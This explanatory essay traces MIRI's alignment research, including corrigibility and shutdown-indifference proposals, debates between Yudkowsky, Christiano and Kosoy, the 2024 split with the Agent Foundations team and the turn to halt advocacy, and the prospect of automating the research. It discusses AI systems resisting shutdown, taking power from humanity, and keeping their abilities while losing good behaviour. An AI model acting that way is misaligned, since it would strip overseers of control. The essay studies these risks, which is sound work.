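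Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, dropped the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. His agent prefers to do more of its task when two futures are the same length, but has no preference between a shorter future and a longer one. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to make its shutdown come earlier or later. Thornley and colleagues trained small agents in simple grid worlds to have these preferences, and he developed the proposal further in 2025. In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal would conflict with it. In 2025 Aran Nayebi proposed giving an agent several utility functions in strict order of priority, with obedience to its operators and protection of the off-switch ranked above its task.

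Thornley's and Nayebi's proposals change the assumptions under which MIRI failed. Soares and colleagues had themselves suggested that a solution might mean abandoning utility maximisation. Even once suitable preferences are designed on paper, developers must still get them into a trained neural network and keep them there as it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky's arithmetic comparison was about that problem.

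### What MIRI's failure is evidence of

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepted much of AGI Ruin, including that AI systems might well take power from humanity permanently and that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties. But he thought Yudkowsky was confident about the difficulty of alignment largely because of Yudkowsky's own experience of working on it. Christiano argued that society had put very little effort into the problem, and that MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He therefore considered MIRI's failure to find a formula "not much evidence that corrigibility is 'unworkable.'" He thought people mostly didn't know how hard alignment was.

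This point is sound, because a failed attempt suggests that a problem is very hard only if the same people would probably have solved an easier one. Suppose somebody thinks corrigibility is equally likely to be moderately hard or very hard, and that MIRI had no chance of solving it if it was very hard. If MIRI had an 80% chance of solving a moderately hard problem, its failure should raise the probability of "very hard" from 50% to 83%. If it had only a 10% chance, the probability should rise to just 53%.

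But besides the failed search, Yudkowsky had an argument that pursuing goals conflicts with accepting shutdown, and the wire example shows this conflict in one precise model. Christiano's point about effort doesn't answer that argument, but he separately objected that Yudkowsky's reasoning about goal-directed systems was too sloppy to support his level of confidence. The theorems also apply only to the model they describe, and Soares and colleagues thought it "quite likely" that the right framework would look nothing like theirs.

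Christiano also said Yudkowsky tended to move from "this will not be easy" to "this will not work". Finding a flaw in one version of an idea does not show that every version fails, because later researchers can choose the details that make it work. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was making this mistake about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

Vanessa Kosoy, whose theoretical work MIRI supported, partly defended Yudkowsky. In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Kosoy (2023) was "quite sympathetic" to the charge of overconfidence but argued that ignorance should still worry people. She gave the example of a rocket whose designers have overlooked something, which is much more likely to explode than to turn out unusually fuel-efficient. Her argument is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make MIRI's failure stronger evidence about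 corrigibility.

Kosoy also thought that much of MIRI's research had wrongly treated formal proof as a model of reasoning in general. If she was right, the failure was partly due to MIRI's method. In the comments, Yudkowsky rejected her description of him as someone who expected to solve the problem on paper. Like her, he did not think theory would be enough, and he wanted humanity to stop and enhance its own intelligence first.

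Soares drew a different conclusion from the same record. In June 2022 he called it "flatly false" that he considered alignment extraordinarily difficult on a technical level. He saw it as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, complicated by the need to master it before spending much time around AGI. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022), he estimated that, at the pace of the previous decade, research like Garrabrant's and Kosoy's would need a century to give people enough understanding. Only three to six people had been trying that kind of research, and he expected "death by problem not assailed" rather than death by a problem that was too hard.

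Soares and Christiano agreed that people had made little serious effort, though Soares was much stricter about which work counted. On his account, the failure is better evidence about how many people were working and how much time was left than about whether anyone could ever solve the problem.

### What they advised other researchers to do

In the last points of AGI Ruin, Yudkowsky wrote that the field could not recognise real progress if it occurred, and that a billion dollars would produce mostly noise. After MIRI published the 2021 chat, a reader had suggested offering top mathematicians such as Terence Tao $5 million to work on alignment for a year. Yudkowsky replied in AGI Ruin that such people had proved themselves in fields where people quickly learn whether an answer is right, and might not do as well without that feedback. He had more hope for paying large rewards after someone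 had produced good work.

He added that reading his list could not make anyone a core alignment researcher, because that required being able to write it unprompted. Christiano disagreed. He thought the list mainly collected points people had made before, and that a report from his own centre described at least ten technical difficulties of the same type and severity. Yudkowsky also complained that humanity had no plan, whereas a world that was going to survive would have a written one. Christiano doubted that successful plans in the real world look like that.

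Yudkowsky's advice to people who wanted to keep working had come two months earlier, in an April 2022 post known as Death with Dignity. He published it on April Fool's Day, but he had said much the same in the chat. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should aim to die with more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On this scale, raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as raising it from 1% to 2%, since both roughly double the odds. The practical point, he had explained in the chat, was to be ready to benefit from an unforeseen breakthrough. That meant working on the world as it seemed to be, without assuming that one particular difficulty would go away. Christiano gave nearly the same advice, including the use of log odds.

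Soares turned this into a test for research proposals. He expected a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not. He compared this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having offspring but produced people who invented contraception. He asked whether a proposal, if it succeeded, would help developers direct an AI through such a change. Training AIs to be truthful failed the test, because it assumed that developers could already make an AI keep to a goal they chose.

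John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions passed Soares's test. Wentworth suspected that very different minds form some of the same concepts. If so, people might learn to find those concepts inside an AI. Soares did not believe the key hypothesis, but he thought it would solve a large part of the problem if it were true. He presented most of the proposals as imaginary conversations and apologised in advance for misrepresenting people. Readers who doubt that the sharp left turn will happen also have little reason to accept his ranking.

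In 2022 Bensinger said that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to replace it. He wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of different approaches, and much of the field could then move to whichever one produced results. He preferred ideas that would probably fail but would help a lot if they worked, over ideas that had better prospects but relied on optimistic assumptions.

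This strategy can have good odds. If a hundred projects each have an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, the probability is zero. Soares similarly said that a hundred fairly uncorrelated research agendas might make him think the odds were good, even if he doubted each one.

Bensinger's proposal also relied on the field to notice which project had worked. But Yudkowsky thought that neither researchers nor funders could tell good work from bad without him "standing over their shoulders evaluating everything", and he said he did not have the stamina for that.

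## The 2024 break with the Agent Foundations team and the turn to policy

Malo Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive in October 2023. In the announcement, MIRI (2023) mentioned that technical research was "no longer our top priority", after a year in which the institute had turned towards the general public. MIRI gave its reasons in three statements during 2024. The Agent Foundations team was still part of MIRI when the first appeared, but by the third the team had left and MIRI no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time.

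### What MIRI said in 2024

In January 2024 Bourgon wrote in MIRI's strategy update that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and that MIRI would probably prioritise policy and communications over research from then on. MIRI still planned to continue its alignment programmes and enlarge the research team.

Bourgon also reported that MIRI had polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, and that their median forecast for AGI was 9 years, or about 2032. The majority said under ten years, but one forecast of 52 years pulled the mean up to 14.6. In 2017 the staff had still thought it fairly likely that nobody would build AGI before 2035.

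By the deadline argument, if Agent Foundations research needed a century at its old pace, as Soares had estimated, it would have to go about eleven times faster to finish in nine years, or about seven times faster to finish in 14.6. Both the century and the time left are rough guesses, but even if the research needed only fifty years, it would have to go more than five times faster to finish in nine.

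In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had come to doubt as AI advanced that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus or moving it to fiscal sponsorship, in which MIRI would have remained its legal home while the team ran itself on donations earmarked for it. MIRI did not explain why it rejected both options. It praised the team for "stellar work" and for making a real attempt at a crucial problem.

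That December, MIRI (2024) extended the judgement to the whole field, writing that research there and at MIRI had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research. This judgement covered all of MIRI's alignment work, unlike the one from December 2020, but it was still about speed. MIRI did not name a result that had turned out wrong, or a problem that had turned out to have no solution, in any of the three statements.

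### Demski's account of the split

Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, was blunter. He wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. The process leading to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. By August he had been unemployed for just over a month, had no grant yet, and was asking readers to support him directly. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to keep doing roughly the same research.

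His main question is when one intelligence can trust another. An agent that can rewrite itself has to decide whether to trust the version it will become, which may be smarter than it is. It can't predict that version in detail, so it has to rely on general principles, such as an understanding of the new version's goals. People will face the same difficulty with an AI smarter than they are.

Demski also gave a rare account of MIRI's secrecy. Secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and his impression was that this slows it down significantly, "contrary to some views at MIRI". Soares, for example, had expected nondisclosure to speed the research up on balance. Demski also never understood how a secret result would help. The idea at MIRI was that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but he was never clear what. This is one person's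 impression, but Demski had worked under the policy for years. If he is right, the policy contributed to the slowness MIRI later complained of.

### Seeking an international halt

In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky said he did not expect the world ever to coordinate well enough to stop AI development. Bourgon wrote in 2024 that the difficulties of an agreement to stop it had looked obvious. Until recently, MIRI had put much more hope in finding a technical way to keep dangerous AGI from spreading, even though nobody had made much progress on one.

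MIRI changed its mind because it had lost more of its hope in a technical solution and because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. People outside the field had also reacted better than MIRI expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened it by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

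MIRI wants an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. If governments won't go that far yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decide to.

Bourgon thought such efforts "very unlikely to save us" but liked every other plan he knew of even less. His evidence supports only a little optimism, because it concerns people's willingness to listen, whereas a treaty would require governments to give up something they want. A critic argued later in 2024 that a halt would come only after some alarming event had persuaded most experts, and that advocacy would make little difference by then. Bourgon had partly anticipated this argument. He thought that policymakers who have done the groundwork before a disaster can build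 on it afterwards.

Some readers worried that if alignment research made apparent progress in the next few years, people who had heard from MIRI how hard it was might dismiss its other warnings too. One reply was that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. Another was that the case for a halt needs only the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. People can accept that premise without believing a solution is generations away, and some of MIRI's staff were much more optimistic than Soares.

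### Making people smarter first

Soares and Yudkowsky believe that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of ability. They think people should use a halt to enhance their own intelligence, for example through uploading (running a human mind on a computer), and then leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if nobody ever built superintelligence, so a halt has to end eventually, but regulators may find it hard to tell when it has become safe to proceed. This is part of why Soares suggested that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work on human enhancement or uploading, where the risks are far lower and success is easier to recognise.

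Enhancement takes too long to replace a halt. One commenter on the January update expected embryo selection to need decades or generations, and saw no feasible way for gene editing or uploading to work within a few decades. Another replied that scientists already know enough gene variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. Even if that is right, a child from an embryo selected for intelligence in 2024 would be only about seven in 2032, the year of MIRI's median forecast.

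Other readers disliked uploading because whoever owns the server has absolute power over the uploaded person, and because an upload that runs very fast and keeps modifying itself could become the uncontrolled superintelligence that everybody was trying to avoid. When somebody asked whether MIRI itself would work on enhancement, the answer was that encouraging others would probably make more sense.

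The proposal also revived an old dispute. In an online debate in December 2025, a long-standing critic recalled arguing more than twelve years earlier against MIRI's plan to build a friendly AI. A defender of MIRI conceded that people had argued at the time for building the AI and against enhancement, and that enhancement now looked like a much better bet. The defender allowed that MIRI might have planned, more than a decade earlier, to build such an AI itself and take over the world with it, but thought this unlikely and objected to people treating it as common knowledge. The evidence is mixed. In a video posted no later than 2011, Yudkowsky said his job was to work out how to build a friendly AI and then build one. In a 2008 paper, however, he had said he was not strongly confident that this was easier or safer than enhancing humans, and that he might switch jobs if it wasn't. On that reading,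 he had always allowed for the 2024 change, though it came late.

### Objections to giving up on research

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented in a footnote to the January update. She accepted a push for regulation in the short term but thought MIRI was better suited to research in the longer run, and she wanted it to hire more empirical researchers. She thought MIRI could work on what regulators need, such as safety standards, and use its Agent Foundations experience to produce theoretical frameworks. She expected more from convincing scientists and decision-makers at AI labs than from new regulation within one to three years.

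MIRI followed part of this advice. Its new Technical Governance Team studies questions such as how to monitor the computing power used for frontier AI. According to MIRI's *Research* page, the team has also examined the limits of safety tests, which can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. Agent Foundations does not appear to be involved in this work.

A commenter on the update made a more basic objection, that hardly anyone had tried to solve alignment. Perhaps ten to twenty people had attacked it directly with original ideas, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The commenter compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted. Henri Poincaré and Hendrik Lorentz had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the final step. Progress can look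 impossible to people in such a field when they just have the wrong concepts. The commenter thought somebody might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps suddenly, and wanted more support for people with their own approach to it.

Soares had made much the same complaint in 2022. He and the commenter differ mainly about the odds of success. The examples of Einstein, Newton and Darwin don't help much with estimating those, since they are famous because they succeeded, and there is no list of people who spent ten years on a deep confusion and got nowhere. But the objection does weaken any inference from MIRI's failure to everyone else's, because if MIRI's assumptions held it back, a group with different assumptions might do better.

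After the June newsletter, a reader asked why an organisation that wants a pause would drop work that a pause would make useful. The reader argued that the point of a pause is to use the extra time, and that even if the plan is to raise a generation of smarter people, one would presumably want to give them as much earlier research as possible. In the reader's view, fiscal sponsorship would have let MIRI help without making the research its own priority.

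Rob Bensinger answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. It was open both to work that would help only after a halt and to work that might help without one. But he said its leaders did not have enough combined hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the research existed.

This goes further than the newsletter, where MIRI had said that time was too short, a problem that a long enough halt would remove. If the leaders would not support the team even with a halt in view, they must have doubted the research, thought that other people should do it, or considered it a poor fit for an advocacy group. Bensinger did not say which. Other readers thought the split might suit both sides, because the team could now raise money from people who disliked MIRI's politics and MIRI could take more controversial positions.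 At first, a new organisation that applied for funding on behalf of several of MIRI's former researchers received only fairly small amounts.

### Whether AI could do the research in time

The research might also speed up without a halt to AI development. In 2024 one supporter of the team drafted an open letter arguing that AI systems might soon be able to help with this kind of research, and that somebody should keep the theory ready for when they could. The supporter dropped the letter after deciding that the team would be better off in an organisation that believed in its work.

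AI has since become far better at mathematics, and as of late 2026 it regularly solves open research problems, some of them famous. In an early example, an OpenAI model, working on its own, disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. MIRI wrote a policy memo about that result. In August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026), leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices to discuss what would be left for them to do.

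Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, bases its strategy on this. It argues that theory suits automation because proofs are very good at filtering out false progress. But it notes that researchers need judgement about which theorems to prove, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. At its launch, Resolution thought AI systems still had less of this judgement than the best human researchers, and it was not confident that automation would work in time.

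Agent Foundations aims at deconfusion, so most of its work is finding definitions. If AI made a share p of the work instant and left the rest as slow as before, the research would go 1/(1 − p) times as fast. If proofs were half the work and AI did only those instantly, the research would go twice as fast. To reach the elevenfold speed-up implied by Soares's century and the staff's median forecast, AI would have to take over about 91% of the work, including much of the search for concepts.

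In the summer of 2026, participants in the online discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* considered whether mathematicians who feared for their jobs could take up MIRI's old problems. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the logical induction paper, did not think anyone could direct them to the parts that matter. In his experience, people seldom pursue a large unresolved question for years while questioning their own basic concepts. He guessed that even three times as much alignment research as had been done in the previous two decades would not come close to a solution.

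Another participant thought many of the problems were too hard or too vague. Proofs about arbitrary programs are mostly out of reach. The five-and-ten problem seems to require a theory of what would happen if a program did something it provably doesn't do. Such a theory has to describe something that cannot exist, and somebody must first decide what properties the theory should have, which is a philosophical question. An AI system whose strength is proving precise statements would face the same difficulty, though AI can also help write the statements. Lionel Levine, a mathematician, used Claude and GPT to produce eight research agendas with more than a hundred pages of open problems in AI safety. Benson-Tilsen doubts whether such lists contain the problems that matter.

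### MIRI and its former team since 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that everyone will die if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and "the present understanding of AI". Their case for stopping therefore rests partly on the slow progress of alignment research, including MIRI's. In its fundraiser that winter, MIRI (2025) said that technical research had been its main focus until about 2022 and that it still supported a small amount. On its website, MIRI now writes that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency", referring to its whole history, which includes building up the field as well as research.

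A MIRI employee, apparently Duncan Sabien, judged the older programme more favourably in comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. His personal opinion was that Agent Foundations had been "a slam dunk at the time", because the team did good research and other people took up many of its ideas. He also said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 was "absolutely the right bet" but produced essentially nothing. He did not name it, and the dates match the 2017 programme only loosely. He praised Agent Foundations for its influence on how people discuss agency, which is compatible with the leaders' view that it would not produce an aligned AI in time.

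MIRI had worried that the people who once paid for its alignment research might not pay for advocacy. According to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI raised $3.4 million against a goal of $6 million, and more than half of its roughly 350 donors were new. It then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with the fundraiser, these two donations roughly tripled its reserves.

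Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat now continue the old research at Resolution, with Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni. They work on what concepts are, on trust between agents, and on better foundations for game theory. In July 2026 the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving called it its biggest grant yet for technical AI safety. Of that, $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The money is for the whole organisation, not just this research, but it is far more than MIRI spent in any year from 2019 to 2024, when its annual spending never exceeded $7.7 million.

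The team joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI can speed up its work. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen wrote that it was unclear how much AI would help, and that he had worried about contributing to research that makes AI more capable. He thinks the team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. Like MIRI's leaders, he generally prioritizes delaying or stopping the race over technical safety research, but he sees some value in "continuing to chip away" at the problem in the meantime.
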